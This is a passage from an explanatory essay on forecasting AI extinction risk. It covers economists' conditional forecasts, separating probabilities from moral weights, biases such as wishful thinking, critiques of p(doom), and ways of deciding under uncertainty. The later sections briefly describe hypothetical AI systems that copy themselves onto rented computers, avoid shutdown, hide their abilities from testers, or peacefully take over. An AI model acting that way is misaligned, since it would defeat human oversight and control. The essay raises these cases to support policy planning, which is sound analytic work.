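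Mean probabilities total 100% if each person's answers do, but medians may not. In a survey of economists about AI progress by 2030, the mean probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which total 100%. The medians were 38.3%, 50% and 10%, which total 98.3%.

### Disagreement about progress or about its effects

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the sources of disagreement about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Conditional forecasts can help separate the factual question of how fast AI will progress from the causal question of what that progress will do.

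The survey of economists was designed to separate them. It is part of a study by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, who collected forecasts of economic growth and other outcomes between October 2025 and February 2026. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. To test this, the researchers used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, to measure how widely the forecasts spread. Write Y for economic growth, R for whether AI progress is rapid, and I for a forecaster picked at random. With V for variance, E for an average and a vertical bar for "given", the total splits into four parts:

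V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V[E[Y | R, I] | R]] + E[V[E[Y | R] | I]] + V[E[E[Y | R] | I]]

The table explains the parts in the same order and gives their shares for the economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
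| Each person's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from the uncertainty individual economists express rather than from disagreement between them. About 98% of the disagreement is about how much growth a given pace of progress would bring, which contradicts Cunningham. The pattern was similar for other outcomes. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects made up a larger part of the total variance, at 39.7%, while disagreement about progress made up only 0.2%.

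The 0.3% doesn't mean that economists agree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. With only two scenarios, the last part of the formula simplifies to

(m₁ − m₀)² × the variance of people's probabilities of rapid progress

where m₁ is the group's average growth forecast with rapid progress and m₀ is its average without. The published figures imply that these differ by only about one percentage point, so even a large disagreement about progress has little effect on the growth forecasts. If everyone expected rapid progress to raise growth to 30% a year, the same disagreement about progress would matter far more. The result therefore depends on the outcome and on who answers. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations of AI.

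The scenarios could also hide some disagreement about progress. Two economists might both assume "rapid progress" while imagining very different machines, and the method would count the difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The researchers think this was a small problem, because people who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about effects. But the two scenarios' median growth forecasts, 2.0% and 2.6%, are too close to explain much of the 16.1%.

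Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for catastrophic risk, but other evidence suggests something similar. The two sides in the 2023 collaboration gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. The panel's median estimate of risk by 2100 changed only fivefold between slow and rapid progress. The superforecasters' lower total for Carlsmith's chain came entirely from its later premises. The division is less clear over long periods, however, because the sides did disagree about how quickly AI would move far beyond human ability.

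Two people can do a simpler version of the test by swapping parts of their forecasts. Suppose a worried person gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, for a total of 18%. A sceptic gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with risks of 2% and 0.2%, for a total of 0.38%. If the sceptic accepted the worried person's view of progress, the sceptic's total would rise only to 0.92%. Accepting the worried person's view of the effects instead would raise it to 12%. These two should therefore discuss what AI would do before they discuss benchmarks.

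## Separating forecasts from moral weights

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do, because they give the outcomes different moral weights. An outcome's moral weight is how much it counts in a decision compared with other outcomes, whatever its probability. People find it hard to keep moral weights separate from probabilities. Their values can change the probabilities they report, and claims that sound like value judgments can contain forecasts.

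### Three people and one precaution

Suppose a government is considering a precaution against human extinction by 2100. The precaution would do as much harm as the loss of 1 million lives, for example by delaying new medicines, and would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth, so a 10% risk would become 9.9%. Ana puts the risk at 10%, while Ben and Carl put it at 0.5%. Ana and Carl count the 8 billion lives that extinction would end. Ben also counts the people who would never be born, for a total of 800 billion lives.

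Write p for the probability of extinction, f for the fraction of it that the precaution removes, W for the number of lives counted and C for the cost in lives. The precaution is worth its cost if p × f × W is greater than C, so

break-even probability = C / (f × W)

For Ana and Carl this is 1 million / (0.01 × 8 billion), or 1.25%. For Ben it is 0.0125%.

| Person | Probability | Lives counted | Break-even probability | Expected lives saved | Decision |
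|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 8 billion | 1.25% | 8 million | Act |
| Ben | 0.5% | 800 billion | 0.0125% | 40 million | Act |
| Carl | 0.5% | 8 billion | 1.25% | 400,000 | Don't act |

We can find out what divides them with a swap test, which replaces one part of a person's view with the same part of someone else's and checks whether the decision changes. Carl would act if he accepted either Ana's probability or Ben's weight. Evidence about the risk could bring Carl and Ana to agree, because they differ only on facts, but no forecast will settle his disagreement with Ben, which is only about weights.

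Ana and Ben support the same policy for different reasons, so a change in the precaution's death toll or in the evidence could end their agreement. If the precaution caused 10 million deaths, Ana's break-even probability would rise to 12.5%, above her forecast of 10%, and she would oppose it. Ben's would rise to only 0.125%, still below his forecast of 0.5%. If new evidence cut both forecasts to a tenth, Ana would drop the precaution at 1% and Ben would still want it at 0.05%. When two people differ on both probability and moral weight, comparing ratios helps. Ana's probability is 20 times Ben's and his weight is 100 times hers, so he expects the precaution to do five times as much good as she does.

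The test works only if Ana's 10% is how likely she thinks the outcome is. If she raised it because extinction would be so terrible, her moral weight is counted twice.

### How severity can raise a probability

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed evidence that people adjust an uncertain estimate according to which mistake would be worse. Underestimating a cancer risk could mean finding a tumour too late, while overestimating it may lead only to a few extra check-ups. In one study Weber describes, most people gave "a slight chance" of stomach trouble a higher number than "a slight chance" of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave the phrase a higher number for skin cancer.

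Another experiment asked people for the "true" value of a used car, based on several estimates of its price. Those acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with a car that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more, and so weights the estimates 70% and 30%, gets $2,150. If a buyer and a seller each then shift that answer by a quarter of the $500 gap to avoid the costlier mistake, the buyer says $2,025 and the seller $2,275, although they have the same evidence and trust each source to the same degree.

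Allowing for the greater harm of underestimating a risk can change the reported probability a lot. Suppose each point of underestimation does k times as much harm as each point of overestimation. The estimate that does the least harm on average is the one that the right figure has a 1/(k + 1) chance of exceeding. If a specialist thinks the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and underestimates are nine times as harmful, the specialist should report 9% instead of 5%. A government that reads the 9% as a plain forecast and adds its own safety margin allows for the harm of underestimation twice.

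Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether the severity of an outcome affects how likely people think it is, even when they can see the evidence. Participants saw a picture of an orchard with more than 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple from a randomly chosen tree. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other read that they were sour. Both groups saw the same pictures, in which under 5%, half or over 90% of the trees were bad.

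The poison group gave higher estimates. Severity explained 9% of the variation between people in the first experiment (73 participants), 4% in an exact repeat (100 participants) and 2% in a third version (227 participants). The test statistics imply that the groups' average estimates differed by about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

In a further experiment, all 192 participants read that the apples were poisonous. One group read that the farmer wanted the estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The other read that he could do nothing more to protect his daughter. The first group's estimates were about 3 points higher. In the last experiment, debris from training flights could fall on a town or on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had only one site available. This result is weaker because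 the difference between the two effects was not itself statistically significant.

Harris and colleagues conclude that an outcome's severity doesn't directly distort people's probability estimates, but that people shift their estimates when a decision might depend on them. This is a problem for panels on catastrophic risk, because organisers usually convene them to inform decisions. A shift of 3 percentage points hardly matters at 50%, but it would turn 1% into 4%. The experiments didn't test probabilities that low, so the shift there could be smaller.

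### Wishful thinking

Hope can also affect expectations. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that figures like these don't prove that hope changed anyone's expectations, because the two camps may have known different things, or people may have backed the candidate they thought would win. Similarly, people who expect an AI catastrophe may be worried because of their forecast, rather than the reverse.

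Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the outcome people hope for. In the usual design, people know what share of a deck of cards is marked, and drawing a marked card wins or loses them money. When Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples in which people said whether they expected a marked card, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable, which would raise the share predicting it from 50% to 69%. But in nine samples where people judged how likely the card was, or how confident they were, desirability made almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations).

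Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, found that people favour the outcome they want more when asked to predict the result than when asked which result is more likely. They assigned each of 269 students to a team in a real basketball game by coin flip, and students whose team won got a candy bar. The students watched a video of the game that stopped with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. Of those asked to predict the winner, 75.4% chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both groups chose between two answers, so the difference didn't come from using a finer scale. In a separate survey, people were more inclined to interpret a request for a prediction as a request for a hunch. An organiser should therefore ask "how likely is it?" rather than "what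 do you predict?"

Better wording may not remove the effect. In five samples about more natural events than card draws, Krizan and Windschitl found that people's likelihood judgments were 0.2 standard deviations higher for desirable outcomes, a small but statistically significant difference. Evidence about a new technology may also always be less clear than evidence in a laboratory. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues found that preferences influenced people's predictions of toy car races more when the two cars looked equally fast.

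Some apparent wishful thinking may be an effect of attention. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, people who would win money if a randomly chosen team won its next match gave that team a higher probability of winning than people who would win money if it lost. A follow-up study drew attention to one team without offering any money, and people rated that team's chances higher too. A panel that spends weeks discussing one catastrophe could give it a higher probability for the same reason.

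Threats may produce more wishful thinking than prizes. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants briefly saw one of two patterns and were paid for identifying it. One pattern meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. People were worse at recognising the threatening pattern, especially when it was hard to make out. The effect disappeared when the money at stake was a gain.

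Paying more for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, even though the largest bonus was up to 200 times the smallest. In the fourth, where participants could look for as long as they liked, higher pay reduced wishful thinking only among those who used the chance to become more accurate. Prizes for good forecasts may therefore do little to reduce wishful thinking about a question like extinction by 2100, where the evidence stays ambiguous however hard people look.

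Dread raised estimates in the orchard but lowered them in front of the screen. Control may explain the difference, because the farmer could still protect his daughter, while the people waiting for a shock could do nothing about it. Panelists differ in how much influence they think they have, so an organiser can't correct for dread by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The evidence on whether experts' preferences bias their forecasts is mixed. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted and lower ones to those they didn't. The gap narrowed over the rounds but didn't always close. Some of the gap may have been justified, because a technology that many people want tends to attract money and effort. Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022) found no consistent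 desirability bias in another Delphi study, where participants didn't expect developments any sooner if they had attracted more arguments about their desirability.

### Definitions that contain values

Values can also enter a forecast through the wording of the question. Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe depends on how much value humanity's future loses, so people have to decide which futures are valuable before they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose two people both see a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance that AI systems peacefully take over, leaving people comfortable but without any say in the future. One thinks the peaceful takeover would waste humanity's potential and reports a 21% chance of existential catastrophe, while the other doesn't and reports 1%. Their answers differ because of their values, since they give each outcome the same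 probability.

The last premise of Carlsmith's chain, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, is of this kind. If he had used the superforecasters' median of 40% for it instead of his own 95%, his total would have dropped from 5.1% to 2.2% without any change in what he expected AI systems to do. (The premise isn't purely about values, because the worth of such a future also depends on how the systems would use their power.)

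The definition "a human population below 5,000" doesn't have this problem. Choosing 5,000 rather than 5 million reflects a view about what matters, but the organiser makes that choice once, openly, and every forecaster then answers the same question. However, the definition leaves out the peaceful takeover, which may be what some people fear most. The organiser can cover that with a second question, such as whether AI systems will control most of the world's armed forces and electricity supply in 2100 with no human institution able to overrule them. The 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters did something similar when it included average well-being below 4 out of 10 in its thousand-year question.

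With separate questions, the two people in the example would give 1% and 20%, and each could then decide how bad the second outcome is. The questions should avoid words such as "catastrophic", "unacceptable", "misuse" and "safe", unless the resolution criteria define them in observable terms.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and their successors

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can keep values out of their conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. In the philosopher Audi's account of the argument, scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

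Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act, because no single decision to accept it could suit everyone who relies on it. For example, a doctor about to inoculate a child against polio should demand more certainty that the vaccine batch contains no live virus than a vet about to inoculate a monkey. If the scientist reports a probability, each can apply their own standard. Break-even probabilities depend on the same division of labour, since Ana, Ben and Carl could all take one forecast and compare it with different thresholds.

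Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, which also requires a value judgment. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. This seems right for private beliefs. But a forecaster who publishes a number has also decided to stop looking for evidence and how to round the answer, and the harm a mistake could do can reasonably affect both decisions.

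Later critics looked at how scientists produce their reports. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, and nobody attaches a probability to every such judgment. In work that includes *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not treat values as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to think it is.

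Katie Steele argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that scientists face a further choice when they translate their beliefs into a format policymakers can use. The UN's climate panel, for example, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10% and "unlikely" as at most 33%. A scientist whose estimate wavers between 8% and 12% has to decide which term to use, and can reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

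Organisers can still aim for Jeffrey's division of labour when they elicit forecasts. It works better with numbers and ranges than with broad categories, because a forecaster who can write "8–12%" doesn't have to choose between categories. But Douglas and Steele are right that some value judgments remain, because someone has to choose the questions, classify unclear evidence and pick a rule for combining the answers. For example, the five estimates in the section on expert panels had a mean of 6.3% and a median of 1%, which fall on opposite sides of Ana and Carl's break-even probability. An organiser should therefore repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the decision changes.

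### A procedure for keeping them apart

An organiser can put these lessons into practice in five steps:

1. Define each outcome in terms that people with different values would apply in the same way, and write a separate question for any outcome they might weigh differently.
2. In the first session, ask only for probabilities and for how far the precaution would reduce them. Tell participants that somebody else will decide later how cautious to be, and give them a range in which to record their doubts.
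3. Once the probabilities are in, ask how much each participant wants or dreads each outcome. If those who dread it most give very different probabilities, look closely at the reasons they wrote down.
4. In a second session, preferably on another day, elicit the weights through trade-offs.
5. Work out each person's break-even probability and run the swap test.

Forecasts and moral weights are worth discussing in separate sessions because strong feelings about an outcome can distract people from its probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people facing a fearsome risk often neglect how unlikely it is and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A vivid discussion of what extinction would mean therefore belongs in the second session, on moral weights. That session can also include different people, since specialists in AI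 may know more than others about what AI systems will do but have no special authority on how much future generations matter.

Asking people to rate how bad extinction would be from 0 to 100 produces numbers that nobody can use in a calculation. In a trade-off question, people choose between two outcomes, and the organiser changes one until they are indifferent. For example, one programme is certain to save a million people this year, and another X million people in the year 2300. If someone is indifferent when X is 2, a life in 2300 counts half as much for that person as a life today. A second question should compare saving people who will exist anyway with enabling more people to be born, because many people see these as very different.

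We describe both programmes as certain to work because small probabilities can distort people's answers. *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty* reports that people's choices usually give small probabilities more influence than they should have. If we asked what someone would sacrifice to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, the answer would reflect both how bad they think extinction is and how they react to small probabilities.

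### Disagreements about neither

People who agree on the probability of extinction and on how many lives to count can still disagree about the precaution, often because some doubt it would work. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, Ana's break-even probability would be 12.5%, so she would oppose it while still putting the risk at 10%. Whether a precaution works is a factual question, separate from the probability of extinction. Someone who says "the risk is too small to justify this law" may mean that the law would achieve nothing, and should be asked for a separate estimate of its effect.

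Attitudes to risk also matter. By Ben's figures, the precaution has a 0.5% × 1% chance of preventing extinction, which is 1 in 20,000, and would certainly result in a million deaths. Someone could accept all his numbers and still refuse to accept certain deaths for such a small chance, while someone else might accept more deaths than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster. The organiser can test whether attitudes to risk affect a person's answer by multiplying both the deaths and the chance by ten, and asking about 10 million deaths for a 1-in-2,000 chance. A person who only compares expected lives should give the same answer as before.

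Discounting means giving later outcomes less weight, and even a low rate greatly reduces that weight over thousands of years. Suppose Ben's future people would be born at a rate of 80 million a year for about 9,900 years. If he discounts them by 1% a year, they count as only about 8 billion lives. Adding the 8 billion people alive today makes 16 billion, which raises his break-even probability to 0.625%, so he would now oppose the precaution.

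A disagreement about discounting can be about moral weights or forecasts, depending on the reason for discounting. Someone who thinks that people born later matter less is stating a moral weight, while someone who discounts because humanity may not last that long is making a forecast, which should be consistent with their other beliefs. A 1% yearly chance of extinction compounds to about 63% over a century, so Ben couldn't defend his discount rate as a forecast of extinction while putting the risk by 2100 at 0.5%.

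People can also differ over who has to prove their case. Suppose a panel's estimates of a risk run from 0.1% to 5%, and everyone accepts a break-even probability of 1.25% for a precaution. The risk could well be above or below 1.25%, so people who think the precaution's advocates must show that it is needed will reject it, while people who think developers must show that their technology is safe will adopt it. A better forecast would settle this disagreement only if its whole range fell on one side of 1.25%.

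### Forecasts inside a moral weight

Ben's 800 billion sounds like a moral weight, but it depends on a forecast of how many people will live if humanity avoids extinction this century. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate for Carlsmith's premises, has shown how much such forecasts matter. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. A precaution removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. It raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival secures this century and an uncertain number of later ones, worth v/r on average, so

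value of the precaution = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

In this model, the value of the precaution doesn't depend on the level of risk. A higher risk makes the precaution more likely to prevent an extinction, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterward. The precaution is never worth more than one century of human life, even though the model gives future people full moral weight.

Suppose a century is worth 8 billion lives. If the risk is 10% in every century, the expected future is worth 80 billion lives, and at 0.5% it is worth 1,600 billion. Ben's figure of 800 billion is therefore reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 0.5%. But someone who combined it with Ana's 10% would overestimate the value of the future by a factor of ten, unless they expected the danger to pass. This mistake could change a decision about a precaution that would sacrifice 100 million lives to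 remove 1% of the 10% risk. The expected benefit is 800 million lives if the future is worth 800 billion, but only 80 million if it is worth 80 billion.

The exact cancellation depends on each century having the same value. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the precaution is worth f × v / r. This can be much more than the value of one century, but in this case a higher risk makes the precaution less valuable, which is the opposite of what people usually assume.

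A person who holds that extinction is likely this century and that preventing it would have astronomical value has to believe that the risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there. This is called the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad finds the usual arguments for it unconvincing, including the argument that settling other planets would make humanity safe. Someone who expects AI systems to protect humanity from every other danger might disagree with him. The hypothesis is a forecast, so an organiser can ask directly how likely humanity is to die out by 2200 if it survives until 2100.

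In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that influential calculations of the value of preventing extinction contain three errors. Some calculations treat a precaution as if it reduced the total risk over the whole future, when it is likely to affect only a short period. The difference is large because humanity can have an even chance of lasting a billion years only if extinction risk averages less than about 1 in 14 million per century. Calculations may also ignore the dangers that would remain after the precaution worked. And they often assume that future populations will be as large as the planet or the galaxy could support, although birth rates have been falling in most of the world.

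All three are factual errors, but they affect the number of lives at stake, which people tend to treat as a matter of values. An organiser should therefore ask for the moral weight of one future life separately from the expected number of future lives. The separate answers could change the diagnosis of Ben and Carl's dispute. Carl might count every future person fully and still reject the precaution, if he expected extinction to end or prevent fewer than 20 billion lives. Then he and Ben would disagree about how long humanity will last and how many people will be born, both questions for forecasters.

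## Deciding how far to rely on the numbers

A break-even probability is only as useful as the forecast we compare with it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but if he means cutting a 1% risk by a thousandth, the figure is about 80,000. Nobody has measured the risk or the effect of the mathematicians' work, so anyone asked to pay for that work has to decide how much weight to give the calculation.

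### The case against using them in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give these probabilities no weight. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom has to justify this to them. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, for example, it would have to explain where its estimate of the danger came from. A forecaster could support an estimate with similar past cases, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these exists for extinction caused by AI.

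An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it picks. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparison classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids have never wiped out humanity either, but scientists can estimate that risk from a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out how much rarer large ones are, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments respond to it.

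To show that a track record can't fill the gap, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that the first forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. The numbers are this high because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may score better through luck in the questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, including about 1,000 on events below 1%, and an organiser could ask only those 1,000. But the argument still holds for one-in-a-million risks and for extinction.

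The errors could also be enormous. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole of humanity, and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that an attack causes extinction within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends the trend over another seven, so changing its slope by 1 would change the answer ten-million-fold. People can also go wrong by trying to be modest. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the modest answer is 700 times too high. Errors also multiply in a chain of premises. If six probabilities are each twice as high as they should be, their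 product is 64 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also argue that the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero makes it rational for unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. This last argument is weak because the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and the mean is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

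The economist Tim Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people sometimes make forecasts to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, none of which requires accuracy. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think about what form that power would take. Much of it went into laptops and game consoles, which the company didn't make.

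A total probability of doom has a similar gap, because it doesn't show how any policy would change the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, wants estimates conditional on what people do, according to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He adds that two people may reach the same number from wildly different models. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even "the risk if we do nothing" is hard to define for AI. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us, but companies try to make their AI systems controllable anyway because customers want that.

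### The replies

Defenders of the forecasts answer that governments can't avoid judging how large the risk is. The precaution from the previous section does as much harm as 1 million deaths and removes a hundredth of the risk, so a government that rejects it acts as if the risk were below 1.25%. But this follows only if the government accepts those figures, counts 8 billion lives at stake and decides by comparing expected lives. It might instead reject the precaution because it thinks coercion needs better evidence, whatever the risk. A decision also implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold, so it doesn't support a specific estimate such as 10%.

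Narayanan and Kapoor use probabilities themselves. They say nobody would believe them if they forecast an 80% chance of an alien landing, although alien landings have no comparison class either. They also write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold for that label near 0.015%. So people can make rough judgments about unprecedented events and express them as numbers. Their objection is better understood as an objection to imposing large burdens on other people because of such judgments.

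Unreliability counts against low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast the risk. Their footnote says that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions, so they consider only the reasons why estimates might be too high. Placing the burden there is reasonable, but it doesn't make a low probability more likely to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but it is just as fair to ask whether those policies would be enough if the risk were 20%.

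Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives good reason to think that no single estimate can justify a burdensome restriction. The estimates may still be worth collecting. They don't object to extinction forecasts as research, and they want policymakers to use forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it wasn't very informative, because the question was about exam results.

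titotal goes further and thinks extinction estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. This is harder to defend. The 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters showed that they agreed about the arrival of powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow, which is useful even to someone who believes neither side's total. Numbers can also expose contradictions, such as a total risk that is smaller than one of its parts.

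Changes in a forecast over time can also be informative. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters could watch troops gather at the border. A rise in extinction forecasts might reflect new evidence, or it might reflect a change in the forecasters' mood or in who took part.

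### Four ways to decide without a single number

The 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. A government might therefore face estimates from 0.1% to 20% for extinction by 2100.

An analyst could report the whole range of probabilities and check whether the same option is best throughout, an approach known as imprecise probability. The precaution would save 80,000 expected lives if the risk is 0.1%, and 16 million if it is 20%. It is therefore worth taking at every probability in the range if it would lose fewer than 80,000 lives, and at none if it would lose more than 16 million. It would actually lose 1 million, so the best option depends on which probability is right. The analyst should say so, because picking a narrower range to get an answer would hide the uncertainty again.

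Robust choice means looking for an option that does acceptably well across all the estimates. The table shows expected lives saved minus the cost, and adds a small measure that costs the equivalent of 10,000 lives and removes 1/500 of the risk. "Regret" is how much worse an option does than the best option at the same level of risk.

| Option | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 2% | Risk is 20% | Largest regret |
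|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 million |
| Small measure | +6,000 | +310,000 | +3.2 million | 11.8 million |
| Large precaution | −920,000 | +600,000 | +15 million | 0.9 million |

Only the small measure does some good at every level of risk, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But a government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should choose the large precaution. If the highest estimate were 2% instead of 20%, the same government should choose the small measure. So even a robust choice depends on the decision rule and on which extreme estimates people take seriously.

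Sometimes the choice of decision rule matters less. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated how much various government capabilities would help in different AI crises, then ranked them under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, governments could start with those two before agreeing on any probability. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. And under a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, containing AI systems already in use came first and mobilising institutions scored close to zero.

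Scenarios let planners work out how they would respond to an event without estimating how likely it is. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Planners would ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down. If nobody has that power, the gap is the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. But scenarios don't show how much the government should spend on closing the gap, and the choice of scenarios can mislead planners. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country's plans didn't account for a disease that spread through people without symptoms. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

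A trigger ties a measure to an observable event. For example, a government could pass a law that brings in the large precaution only if independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose a sceptic who puts the total risk at 0.1% sees a 5% chance of that finding, and would raise the estimate to 1.5% if it happened. That is above the break-even probability of 1.25%, so the sceptic can support the law today. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would prefer to act now but should still think the law better than nothing.

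Triggers work only if the warning comes in time. An AI system that hid its abilities from the testers would never set one off. People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

### Risk registers and risk thresholds

Some governments already plan with rough probabilities. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials put each risk in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The probability is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. It covers the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for other risks. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is in the 5–25% band.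 The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because all the listed risks are fairly unlikely.

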